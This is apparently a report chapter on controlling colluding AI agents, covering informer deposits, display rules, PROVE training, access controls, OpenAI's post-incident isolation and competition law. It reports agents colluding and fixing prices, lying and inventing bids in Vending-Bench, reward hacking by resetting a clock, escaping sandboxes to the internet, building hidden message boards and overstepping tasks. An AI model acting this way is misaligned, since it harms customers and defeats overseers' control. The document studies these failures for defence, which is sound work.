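### Paying colluders to inform on each other

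Colluding agents have information about their collusion before any monitor does. In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to use this information to control embodied agents, which operate machines such as robots and vehicles. Outside monitoring of these agents is particularly hard because a robot arm that drops something deliberately looks much like one that drops it by accident.

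Each agent pays a deposit *D* when it joins. If one member of a group of *n* colluders reports the others, it receives their deposits, so informing pays better than colluding when (*n* − 1)*D* exceeds each member's profit from collusion. For the same total profit, a larger group can be broken up with a smaller deposit. Suppose colluders capture 20 tasks worth $10 each in profit and split the money equally. Two colluders would make $100 each, so the deposit has to exceed $100. Five would make $40 each, and an informer would collect four deposits, so a deposit above $10 is enough.

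An informer must put down a second deposit, which it loses if the report proves wrong, to discourage false reports. It must also report before the collusion does any damage, and the system's manager then checks whether the accused agents behave as predicted. Encryption hides the informer's identity from the manager and the other agents, but it can't protect an informer in a conspiracy of two, because the other member will know who made the report.

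Without a deposit, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 always colluded. With a deposit of 1,000, ten times the pay for one task, Gemini stopped, but DeepSeek still colluded 63% of the time and stopped only at 2,000. These thresholds apply with the models' randomness turned down. At higher randomness, stopping collusion took deposits of up to 4,000. Removing anonymity raised DeepSeek's collusion rate at a deposit of 1,000 from 63% to 85%, and removing the reward for informing raised GPT-5.4's rate at a deposit of 500 from 53% to 67%.

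In a separate simulation, two of ten agents physically blocked the others, and the share of tasks completed fell from 70.5% to 62.3%. It returned to 70.5% when one of the two informed on the other. Because the researchers assigned the roles of colluder and informer, this is evidence of the effect of reporting, not of how readily agents would report.

Liu and colleagues also gave a demonstration with a small robot car and two robot arms that competed for blocks. Without the scheme, one arm offered the car a share of its profits for blocking the other, and the car invited bids from both arms. Under the scheme, agents running on every model tested declined to collude.

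### Choosing which sellers buyers see

Online marketplaces can influence prices without accusing any seller of collusion, because they decide which sellers to display. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) analysed two display rules mathematically and tested them on Q-learning programs.

Under the simpler rule, buyers see only the cheapest few sellers. If the sellers compete, they cut prices down to cost to stay visible. Buyers then have less choice but still gain overall if the marketplace shows more than about 37% of sellers. If the sellers are patient and collude fully, they all charge the same high price and share the display slots, so buyers lose choice without saving enough to make up for it.

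In a 2020 working paper, Johnson and colleagues tested the effect of hiding the more expensive of two products offered by competing Q-learning sellers. When the products differed substantially, this lowered prices by 7% but left buyers about 7% worse off. When the products were close substitutes, prices fell by 8% and buyers were 35% better off.

The second rule keeps a price cut profitable for longer. The cheapest seller gets the only display slot and keeps it until it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. Suppose the margin is $1.50, the product costs $1 to supply, and two sellers collude at $1.90. Each earns 90 cents a sale but has the slot only half the time. If one cuts its price to $1.50, it wins the slot, and its rival can't win it back even by giving the product away. The first seller now earns 50 cents on every sale, which is more than it made from 90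 cents on half of them.

Sellers can no longer use a price war to punish a seller that undercuts them, so in theory they compete for the slot from the start and the price falls to cost. The Q-learning programs also cut their prices sharply under this rule, and buyers' gains sometimes exceeded 75%.

The drawback is that buyers see only one seller, and a newcomer with lower costs may struggle to replace it. In the supplement to the 2023 article, Johnson and colleagues prove that the rule can still work if the marketplace occasionally reopens the slot to all sellers on equal terms. They also cover displays of several sellers, but their proof for two slots would need about 6,000 sellers under the demand settings used in the tests.

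### Hiding data and mixing algorithms

Agents charged less in several experiments when they couldn't see their rivals' prices, so a marketplace might try to hide them. But buyers need to compare prices, and a seller's agent can usually read any page that a buyer can. Restricting other data may achieve little. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) describes simulated sellers that set both prices and advertising bids. Giving them extra information about bids made the outcome only slightly more collusive, and the researchers suggest using direct incentives instead of restricting data. They didn't test hiding prices, so their result doesn't contradict the earlier experiments.

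Mixing algorithms is also an unreliable way to disrupt collusion, as Lee's markets showed. In the Cournot experiment without governance, mixed pairs averaged a grade of 3.2 and same-model pairs averaged 3.0. Garra's random seller disrupted collusion more clearly, perhaps because it did not respond to its rivals, whereas another language model might have learned to follow them.

### Reputation, recourse and lasting identity

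Human markets also rely on reputations, courts and people who remember how others behaved. Anthropic observes that agents have "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to", and that their owners can copy or repurpose them at will.

The price of a new account limits the sanction *F* in the deterrence condition. If an agent can abandon a penalised account and open another for $10, a $160 fine effectively costs it only $10. The experiments avoided the problem because their agents couldn't leave and return under new names. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite proposals for permanent cryptographic identities, which would let a marketplace recognise a returning agent. Deposits also help, since the agent pays before it can do any damage, but they can shut out small operators. In Liu's simulation, the recommended deposit of 2,000 was more than a quarter of what an honest agent earned in the whole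 run.

A sanction also works only if someone cares about the loss. A fine won't deter an agent unless its instructions or training make it pursue profit, so the sanction may have to reach the owner, who can change the agent or switch it off.

Sellers in a market can use lasting identities to collude, because a seller can target a rival for undercutting only if it recognises that rival the next day. A reputation system for pricing agents might therefore work better if buyers and regulators could read its records but competing agents could not.

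Recourse means having a way to seek a remedy after being cheated or wrongly punished. The governance graph lets a fined firm return to good standing, but it has no status for a firm that disputes the fine. A firm that specialised for an innocent reason would still have to change its behaviour to regain good standing. The permanent log would at least let a human reviewer check the evidence.

### Who writes the rules

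In the Cournot experiment, the researchers chose the fines and credits themselves. They tried several versions in the same kind of market, kept the one that best reduced severe collusion, and then ran fresh tests. These tests guard against picking a lucky result, but the chosen rules may work better in that kind of market than in others.

Liu and colleagues assume that the system's manager is honest, because a dishonest one could do damage without any colluding agents. But the manager decides whether reports are valid and keeps the informer's deposit when it rejects one, which gives it a financial reason to reject true reports. Sending forfeited deposits to someone else would remove this conflict of interest, whereas automatic payments don't, because they depend on the manager's verdict.

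If a marketplace takes a percentage of sales, lower prices can raise its income by attracting buyers, or reduce it. Johnson and colleagues show that both of their display rules can reduce such a marketplace's income when sellers' costs are very low, in which case it might prefer to leave the collusion alone.

Agents can also write rules for themselves, as they did when they negotiated truces over a shared codebase. But sellers that negotiate their own pricing rules are forming a cartel, so outsiders have to set the limits on pricing.

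### From small simulations to real markets

Detection is much easier in these simulations than it would be in practice. The Cournot institution had data on every firm's output in every round, and its first sanction took effect after about five rounds on average. If a real regulator caught only one case in twenty, deterring a $40 gain would require a sanction above $800, even without false alarms. Garra's program also used the exact competitive and monopoly prices, which a regulator would have to estimate from incomplete data on costs and demand.

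Agents in real markets would also have more time and more ways to adapt. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn that firms might learn to stay just inside fixed thresholds. The researchers have not yet tested markets with three or more firms or markets where firms can communicate. Johnson's display rules have strong theoretical support, but they were tested with Q-learners. Language-model agents could read a display rule in advance and might then respond to it sooner or look for ways around it.

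Many real sellers use pricing programs that don't learn. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) describes an experiment in which people design pricing rules on a dashboard modelled on commercial software. The rule sets prices in every period based on current prices and whether the seller won the last sale. A hidden penalty like Garra's would have no effect on such a program until its owner noticed the lost profit and rewrote the rule. A display rule would affect its sales immediately, but the price would fall only if the owner had already programmed that response.

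## Training and instructing agents against collusion and cheating

Fines, deposits and display rules change what agents gain from breaking a rule. Developers can also change the agents themselves through training or instructions. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes the higher-scoring actions more likely. If colluding or cheating raises the score, training can therefore teach agents to do it.

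### Rewarding evidence instead of outcomes

In the peer-verification game, agents learn to approve each other's work without seeing the required log. A penalty for accepting faulty work can deter this, but the penalty needed grows without limit as their partners become more reliable. Luo and colleagues point out that if the penalty is set very high to be safe, a few rare mistakes would dominate the training signal.

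Their method, PROVE, gives no credit for a lucky guess. It scores each verdict as follows:

| | Agent accepts | Agent rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Complete log arrived, work correct** | +1 | −1 |
| **Complete log arrived, work faulty** | −1 | +1 |
| **Complete log did not arrive** | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting scores one point more than accepting, however reliable the partner is. With the log, a correct verdict earns a point, so an agent can't do well by rejecting everything. To check whether the log arrived, a simple program cuts it into 50-character pieces and looks for at least 99% of them in the partner's messages. The agents never see these scores, but they still get the game's usual feedback, which marks a rule-following agent wrong in most episodes.

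A six-episode run involves hundreds of calls to the model but only 12 verdicts. If each run got a single score, training would reinforce everything in the better runs, including any unsupported approvals. PROVE instead scores each call by a result it affects:

| Call | Score |
|---|---|
| Verdict | That verdict's own score |
| Message to the partner | Average of both agents' verdict scores |
| Private note | Score of the agent's next verdict |
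| Work on the agent's own task | +1 if its answer is correct, −1 if not |

It then compares each call with the same call in other runs of the same tasks. Suppose that in four runs no log arrives in the second episode, and the agent rejects in three and accepts in one. The scores are 0, 0, 0 and −1, so their average is −0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives each rejection +0.58 and the acceptance −1.73. Training makes that acceptance less likely even if the rest of the run went well. If the agent accepted in all four runs, the adjusted scores would all be zero and the verdict would have no effect on training.

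### What the training changed

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 six-episode runs, then tested it for ten episodes on each of ten new task sequences. When the log could not be sent, the results were:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both agents accepted | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Individual verdicts that accepted | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Runs in which mutual acceptance became settled | 100% | 0% |
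| Own tasks solved | 87.0% | 87.0% |

When runs where the log could be sent are included, task success fell by half a percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from a 5.2-point loss to a 4.0-point gain. Scoring the agents' own work seems to have helped maintain task success. In a shorter comparison, task success was 80.8% without this scoring and 86.7% with it, and collusion rose from 8.3% to 25.0% of episodes when the scoring was removed.

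The trained agents came under more pressure than the untrained ones because they kept rejecting. They were told 164 times that a rejection had been wrong, compared with 50 times for the untrained agents. After such feedback, untrained agents wrote a note relaxing the rule 78% of the time, compared with 32% for trained agents. After writing such a note, untrained agents accepted in the next episode 72% of the time, compared with 9% for trained agents. The notes were identified by keywords, and training may have changed how agents phrase them, but the fall in unsupported approvals doesn't depend on how the notes were identified.

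A trained agent paired with an untrained partner also accepted without the log in only 8.5% of its verdicts. The partner still did so in 69% of its own, so it didn't learn from the trained agent's example. A company that trained only half its reviewers would end most mutual approval but would still get unchecked approvals from the other half.

The improvement was much smaller when the log could be sent. Agents accepted without a complete log in 47.5% of verdicts before training and 33.0% after. If logs with altered formatting are counted as complete, these figures fall to 35.0% and 21.0%. A reviewer has no second copy of the log, so it can't easily tell when part is missing.

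In PROVE, training raised the share of faulty work that agents rejected from 25.0% to 70.4%. The higher figure overstates how much better they became at catching faulty work, because it includes runs in which no log could arrive and they therefore rejected almost everything. When agents could receive the log, they still accepted 15 of 28 faulty pieces of work after training, compared with 18 of 26 before (counts calculated from the published percentages). PROVE is therefore good evidence that training can make agents follow a rule under pressure, but much weaker evidence that it makes them better reviewers.

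The trained behaviour persisted when the rule was reworded and when the message limit was halved or doubled, with collusion in at most 1.7% of episodes. But all these tests used the same game, and Luo and colleagues leave open whether the training carries over to other rules. They expect the method to suit rules that a program can check, such as approving code only after its tests pass, but not rules where assessing the evidence takes judgement. The agents must also be unable to tamper with the check, since some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified their own records.

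### When training causes the problem

Vending-Bench 2, a simulation from the testing company Andon Labs, gives a model $500 and a vending machine to run for a year. Claude models lied and formed cartels in this simulation and in its competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 traces some of the misbehaviour to the previous model's training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. Anthropic then dropped this training.

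Anderson writes that the behaviours then disappeared, but the cartels remained. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no lying or power-seeking by Opus 4.8. The model still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models did. In one run, it considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, then colluded anyway, raising the prices of its main drinks by about 34%.

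When Opus 4.8 declined to collude, its stated reasons seemed to be about avoiding punishment, while the older Sonnet 4.5 more often gave ethical reasons. If those stated reasons are accurate, Opus 4.8 is more likely to collude when it expects not to be caught.

Opus 4.8 also earned far less, ending with $2,992 at its maximum reasoning setting compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes this to Opus 4.8 falling for more scams and negotiating worse deals. But the gap was much smaller at a lower reasoning setting ($5,787 compared with $7,971). Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled up the model's working memory. If so, the missing training explains only part of the drop in earnings.

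The misbehaviour returned in later models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls Fable 5 a step back towards the earlier models. NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 later set a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing supplier bids.

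Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 both made a lot of money while behaving dishonestly, and in May 2026 Anthropic was still looking for a way to teach business skills without the misbehaviour. These results don't mean that Anthropic brought the old training back, since much else changes between models, and Anthropic gives no figures for how much that training had contributed.

### How the reward shapes the group

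Anderson distinguishes three ways of training several agents together. Cooperative training rewards the agents for the group's result, credit-sharing training rewards each agent for its apparent contribution, and competitive training rewards each agent for doing better than the others.

Suppose agent A produces work worth 6 points and agent B produces work worth 4. The table shows A's reward under each scheme, using invented numbers and taking A's lead over B as the competitive reward:

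| What A does next | Cooperative | Credit-sharing | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Helps B produce 2 more points | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Takes credit for 2 points of B's work | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Destroys 2 points of B's work | 8 | 6 | 4 |

Only the cooperative reward makes helping worthwhile. But A would also get 12 points for helping B trick the grader into awarding 2 unearned points, so the same reward can teach agents to collude. This fits OpenAI's explanation for the message boards, which is that it believes training with subagents taught its models that collaborating earns rewards. Anderson adds that agents trained to coordinate in few words may develop messages that people can't easily read.

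Credit-sharing rewards one agent for claiming another's work, and the other may respond by hiding what it is doing. Anderson presents this as a prediction. Competitive training rewards both theft and sabotage, and the vending-machine results are the best evidence that the risk is real. Training agents to resist manipulation by rivals may also make them hold on to their goals when people try to correct them.

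Anderson doubts that developers can fix this by adding an AI grader that penalises bad behaviour. As long as the behaviour earns a high reward, training also favours agents that do it more subtly or work together to hide it. OpenAI plans to use more such graders, which it calls alignment reward models, across its reinforcement learning. The graders may catch a lot of obvious misconduct, but Anderson's concern is serious because OpenAI's monitors rely on agents writing openly about what they intend to do. PROVE avoids the problem by using a fixed check that gives the unwanted behaviour a low score, but few real tasks have a check that simple.

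### Telling agents not to

Instructing agents takes far fewer resources than training them, and it can push prices below the level of ordinary competition. The two GPT-5-mini agents that Keppo and colleagues told not to collude charged $1.04, barely above the $1 cost. Under that market's demand formula, each seller would earn about 2 cents per potential customer, compared with 22 cents under ordinary competition. Buyers would benefit, but few sellers would keep an instruction that reduced their profits this much.

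The same kind of instruction can also fail, as the written prohibition did in the Cournot market. This may be because the right response is less clear there than in the pricing task. A pricing agent can obey by charging less, but a firm that specialises in the products it makes cheaply may not realise that it is dividing the market.

OpenAI's production set-up includes a system prompt with standing instructions for agents to stay within bounds and avoid harm. In preliminary experiments on ExploitGym, OpenAI compared this set-up with the simple prompts it uses to test research models, and found that the production set-up could cut attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

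The hundredfold reduction may not be due to the prompt alone, because OpenAI changed the harness (the software that runs the agent and connects it to its tools) at the same time. OpenAI's report describes the prompt and harness as ChatGPT's in one part and as those of its coding tool, Codex, in another. It also doesn't give the original rate, so we can't work out how many attacks would remain.

Even a very low rate of attacks may be too high when a company runs many agents. Suppose 10% of agents would attack outside infrastructure with the simple prompt and 0.1% with the production set-up. If 1,000 agents in the production set-up choose independently, the chance that at least one attacks is still 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the agents use a common message board, one successful agent can then share its methods with the rest.

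### Teaching agents to stop

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on tasks they could not solve legitimately, so it would help if agents reported an impossible task and stopped. OpenAI's training had sometimes taught them to do the opposite. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a specific timestamp, but the interface did not let it set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and earned a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during one of the training runs behind the research model.

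Rewarding agents for stopping can make them give up on tasks they could have solved honestly. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing, and a report that the task is impossible earns *s*. An agent that maximizes its expected score will stop when its chance of success falls below *s*. If cheating would earn it the full point half the time, *s* would have to exceed 0.5 to make stopping the better choice. The agent would then also give up on every task that it had less than an even chance of solving honestly.

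Trainers can avoid this by deliberately making some tasks impossible and rewarding a report only on those tasks. PROVE similarly includes some training runs where the log can't arrive and the agent should withhold approval, and others where the log can arrive and the agent should check it.

Anthropic tests for this behaviour with deliberately impossible computer tasks, such as tagging an issue that doesn't exist on the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent should report the problem, but it may instead create the issue and tag it without telling the user. Opus 4.8 overstepped in this way less than any earlier Claude model, and instructions discouraging it reduced the behaviour further. Anthropic doesn't attribute the improvement to any particular training.

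OpenAI's published training plan does not explicitly include teaching agents to stop when a task is impossible. The closest items are training models to be more honest about uncertainty and failure, and reducing behaviour that exploits weak graders or tools. OpenAI also plans more training on the risks of unauthorised access, and limits on how bad a model's behaviour may get during training before staff step in. Honesty about failure is not enough, because an agent can break into a system and then truthfully report that it failed its task.

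An agent that stops must also resist other agents that urge it to continue. Most of Vaid's agents copied a cheat that had been accepted, despite instructions to stop and explain. One agent in the Hugging Face attack stopped, then resumed when a peer told it to. OpenAI plans to train agents to resist manipulation through unverified channels, which would include the kind of message board these agents used.

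Opus 4.8's results suggest that this deserves attention even in a model that otherwise does well. Outside testers looked for attempts to undermine AI safety measures in an audit with 346 starting scenarios. They found only one clear and serious case, in which Opus 4.8 was following another AI system's instructions.

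## Access controls and isolation

If an agent follows another AI system's harmful instructions, the damage it can do depends on what its accounts and tools allow. Access controls set those limits outside the model, so they apply even if the model's training fails.

### The life of a tool call

Suppose one of the charger shops now uses several agents, and its support agent wants to email a customer about a refund. A language model only produces text, so it can't send the email itself. It writes a request, and other software decides whether to carry it out. In a well-controlled system, this happens as follows:

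1. The agent writes a request that names the tool and fills in the details, in this case the recipient and the text of the email.
2. An identity check establishes which agent sent the request and whom it works for. The agent proves this with a credential, such as its own digital key.
3. A policy check compares the request with written rules. The shop might allow emails only to the customer in the open refund case and send every other request to an employee for approval.
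4. If the request passes, a program carries it out in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. This one can reach the mail server and nothing else.
5. The system records the request, the decision and the result in a log that the agent can't change.
6. If a monitor or an employee later spots a problem, the shop revokes the credential, and the system refuses the agent's next request.

The first step depends on the agent's judgement, and the rest depend on how well people set up the system. For example, if the rules check only an email's recipient, they will allow an email that goes to the right customer but contains somebody else's address.

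Access rules are usually based on least privilege, the principle that each agent gets only the tools, data and channels its current task requires, and only for as long as it needs them. A support agent, for example, needs one customer's record, not the whole customer list.

OpenAI's software store broke this principle. Agents used it to install packages, which normally requires only reading from a store, but they could also leave files there. According to OpenAI, many agents shared one login to the store and used it to build their first message board, without exploiting any flaw.

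### Rights that combine

Suppose a shop's support agent can read customer records but can't email anyone outside the shop, while its marketing agent can send such emails but can't read the records. Neither can leak the customer list alone. But if both can use the same notes file, the support agent can copy customers' details into it and the marketing agent can paste them into a newsletter. This could happen without either agent intending harm, for example if the support agent saves a summary of recent complaints that includes names and addresses.

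Checking pairs of agents isn't enough either. Here no two agents can leak the records, but all three can:

| Agent | Can read | Can write to |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Customer records | Case notes |
| Planning | Case notes | Campaign plan |
| Marketing | Campaign plan | Outside email |

To find such leaks, the shop can draw an arrow from one place to another whenever some agent can read from the first and write to the second. The group can leak the records if the arrows form a path from the records to the outside world. A program can search for such paths quickly, whereas a monitor of the agents' behaviour might have to test every possible group of agents. Removing any one arrow breaks this path, so the shop could stop the planning agent from reading the case notes.

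Permissions can combine in the same way. One of Das's agents left a note that led a later agent, which had more permissions, to delete files. OpenAI draws a similar lesson from what happened in July, warning that agents can combine weaknesses, credentials and permissions into a route that nobody would notice by assessing each one separately.

Companies often split rights so that one employee requests a payment and another approves it. This protects the company only if the second employee checks the request. In the peer-verification game, agents usually stopped insisting on the evidence within a few episodes, so splitting rights between two agents may protect much less than it appears to.

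### Permission policies

Steps 2 to 4 need rules that a program can apply. *Progent* (2025) provides a language for writing these rules and wraps each of an agent's tools in code that checks every call against them. A rule allows or forbids a tool under stated conditions, such as a particular recipient, and can specify what happens after a refusal. Because an ordinary program applies the rules, an agent can't persuade it to ignore them.

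In Progent, a developer can set general access rules, and a language model can then draft narrower ones for each user's request and update them as the work proceeds. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand, and that hostile text in a tool's output may lead the model to loosen them. It also notes that Progent offers tools for validating rules. Such tools can find malformed or overlapping rules, but they can't tell whether a valid rule gives an agent more access than its task needs.

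Progent also checks only tool calls, so it doesn't block harmful text in an agent's answers. This is more serious in a group, where one agent may take another's answer as instructions. A rule applied to each call separately would also allow every step of the leak above, since all three agents are using tools and files they are allowed to use.

To stop the leak, the policy has to track where data came from. It could mark a file as confidential once an agent that has read customer records writes to it, and then block any agent that has read that file from sending email outside the shop. But the label spreads, so after a few days of shared work, most of the shop's files might carry it, and the marketing agent couldn't send any outside email.

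### Identity and delegated authority

An agent usually acts for somebody else, so a system needs to know what that person has authorised as well as which agent is making the request. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South and colleagues proposed using three credentials. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the third records what the user has allowed the agent to do. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another. A user could cancel the third credential without changing a password or affecting other agents.

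Access limits are harder to enforce when agents delegate work to each other. Suppose a manager agent may issue refunds of up to $200 and asks a subagent to handle a complaint about a $30 charger. The subagent should get a limit of $30. If it uses the manager's login instead, it gets the full $200, and no one can tell from the log which of the two issued a refund. Even with separate credentials, ten subagents with a $200 limit each could together pay out $2,000, so the limit has to cover the whole group.

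In the July attack, a system that checked delegated authority could have refused to accept one agent's "GO" to another as authorisation. But such a check helps only if the action has to go through it. These agents used a stranger's exposed login, so they looked like that stranger to the website they entered.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues, argues more broadly for shared systems outside the agents. These systems would trace actions to an agent and its user, give agents their own channels, and let people undo some of the agents' actions. Both papers are mainly proposals, so they give little idea of how much misconduct identities would prevent in practice.

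### Separate accounts, separated channels and rate limits

Agents that share a machine can each have their own account, with no permission to change the others' files or stop their programs. Two low-severity cases at OpenAI suggest that separate accounts can limit the damage to one user's work, though they wouldn't have prevented the actions themselves. A new monitoring system missed both actions when the company replayed some tasks in which a model had misbehaved. In one case, the model explored other machines belonging to its own user for no good reason, and tried but failed to get into machines belonging to other employees. In the other, its commands kept hanging, so it ran one that ends every process its account is allowed to end.

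Separating the agents' communication channels is less dependable, because agents may find another place to leave messages, as some of Das's did. OpenAI removed the shared login from new jobs in early July and restricted what agents could request from the software store, but the agents could all still reach the same service and soon rebuilt their message board. By mid-August, OpenAI had begun removing vulnerable shared services altogether, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It was also cutting back standing privileges, which are rights an account holds all the time and not just for one task.

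A rate limit caps how often an agent can use a tool. In a common design, an agent gains *r* calls a minute and can save up to *b* of them, so in *t* minutes it can make at most

*b* + *rt*

calls. With *r* = 2 and *b* = 10, that is 130 calls in an hour. An agent that sent 30 requests a second, the rate Anthropic's job-queue agents reached, would make 108,000. The limit doesn't remove the reason to race, and each agent will probably use its full allowance, but it caps the waste.

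A limit on each agent is less effective against a large group. Fifty agents with this allowance could together make 6,500 calls an hour, and an agent that can open new accounts could get a new allowance with each one. The cap therefore has to apply to the person or company the agents work for, which requires the identity check to be reliable.

### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused its frontier models on research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided job by job which could resume. In August, many jobs involving Astra, its next, more capable model, were still waiting for stronger protections.

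Under the new design, high-risk code runs in virtual machines, which are software imitations of separate computers. One set of network controls surrounds each sandbox, and an independent set surrounds the whole cluster of machines. OpenAI built other controls to prevent jobs from changing their own network boundaries. It intends that breaking into one job or service will not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network.

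That work was still under way on 20 September, when another agent, on a training task that involved searching, got online and sent a question to an outside chatbot. According to a Japanese news report (日本時事新聞, 2026, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*), the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. But the agent ran for two and a half hours in all (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks at two independent layers.

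Later that month, OpenAI announced that frontier models would have no internet access during training. It also repeatedly has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what they found, including ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways for agents on isolated tasks to communicate. Environments built to be secure still had these gaps, though it is better for OpenAI's own testers to find them first.

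Stopping an agent is now much faster. Each time a research job requests more text from a frontier model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a monitor halts a job by sending its identity number to a central system called Control Room, and the job's next request fails. Because the check happens where the model produces its output, it works even if the researcher's program has no stop button. If Control Room breaks down, the models stop producing output.

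A halt can take up to 35 seconds, because the software briefly stores each permission instead of looking it up every time. At 30 requests a second, an agent could make about 1,050 requests in 35 seconds and 270,000 in two and a half hours. However, the 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to stop the job, and the September agent had been running for some minutes before anyone looked at it. OpenAI now stops the job automatically in the most clear-cut case, when its monitors detect that a model in research has reached the internet.

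Isolation is the main protection only until staff begin to use a model for real work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which came out in November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages, as 日本時事新聞 describes:

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff use it for real work outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
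| Public release | Individuals and organisations use it widely | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

Alignment here means training a model to behave as its developers intend, and classifiers are programs that detect dangerous requests or output. OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm at that stage. The groups of agents used in research can also be larger than any a customer would run. OpenAI once had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow.

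A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI also wants structured evidence of safety before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* takes aviation and nuclear power as examples but treats their level of rigour as a distant goal.

### Why controls should overlap and be independent

OpenAI's technical report recommends several overlapping controls for every security goal, because nobody should assume that any one of them is fully robust. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of getting past each of three controls. If the controls fail independently, its chance of getting past all three is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If there is also a 1% chance that a shared flaw, such as one in a common login system, lets the agent past all three, the overall risk rises to about 1 in 100. A fourth control that uses the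 same login system would hardly reduce it.

If each of 1,000 independent agents has a 1-in-8,000 chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is about 12%.

The controls also need regular testing because the systems around them keep changing, and a review at launch would miss gaps that open later. OpenAI points out that several small changes, made over days or weeks and seemingly unrelated to security, can together open a gap.

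### What isolation cannot prevent

Some agents need access that also makes them dangerous. Once OpenAI's staff start using a model internally, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk. OpenAI's monitors therefore watch especially for agents that send confidential data where they shouldn't.

Other harms need no unusual access. Pricing agents can keep prices high using only public listings and the right to set their own prices. Least-privilege rules still allow both, because the agents need them to do their job.

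A reviewing agent also needs the right to approve work. The system could refuse any approval until the complete log has arrived, which would have blocked all the unsupported approvals in the peer-verification game. But the log's arrival does not prove that the agent read it properly.

Isolation also does not stop an agent from learning bad habits. The agent that copied the program it was supposed to recreate did not need internet access to do so, and it was rewarded for the copying during training. If nobody notices a reward like that, the model may keep the habit after it leaves the sandbox.

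## Competition law and AI regulation

Agents can keep prices high by watching each other's public prices. Access controls can't stop this, and competition law may not either, because its main rules against price fixing apply to sellers that agree with each other.

### The agreement requirement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on price fixing, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, along with "concerted practices". In a 1972 case about dye makers, the EU's Court of Justice held that companies engage in a concerted practice when, without reaching an agreement, they knowingly cooperate instead of taking the risks of competing. This requires some contact between the companies, such as one telling another what it plans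 to charge.

Tacit collusion is generally lawful because it needs no contact. The US Supreme Court described it in *Brooke Group* (1993) as "not in itself unlawful". In *Twombly* (2007), the court ruled that a lawsuit can't proceed if customers allege only that sellers behaved alike. The EU court similarly held in a 1993 case on wood pulp producers that matching prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them.

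Lawyers debated this gap long before AI. Donald Turner defended it in 1962, arguing that a seller with few rivals can't sensibly ignore their prices, so a court that ordered it to do so would be ordering it to act irrationally. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that sellers choose to keep prices high and could be punished for that choice like any cartel. The courts have mostly sided with Turner.

One practical reason for requiring proof of an agreement is weaker when software sets prices. Joseph Harrington pointed out in 2018 that nobody can inspect a manager's mind for a plan to retaliate, but a regulator can test how a program responds to a rival's price cut. He proposed prohibiting pricing programs that keep prices high by rewarding and punishing rivals. If the program uses a language model, the regulator would have to test it with the shop's prompt, memory and data, since all of these affect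 its prices.

### Messages, public prices and shared vendors

Suppose the charger shops' agents message each other and settle on a minimum price, as Anthropic's agents did within three rounds. If the owners had done this themselves, it would be ordinary price fixing. It is harder to say whether the agents' deal counts as an agreement between the owners, but contract law suggests that it could. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, lets software agents form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the terms.

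A criminal case would be harder to bring, because the Supreme Court has required proof of intent in criminal antitrust cases since 1978. Keppo and colleagues quote a Justice Department official's warning about "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement". In the purest case, no person would have intended anything beyond making a profit.

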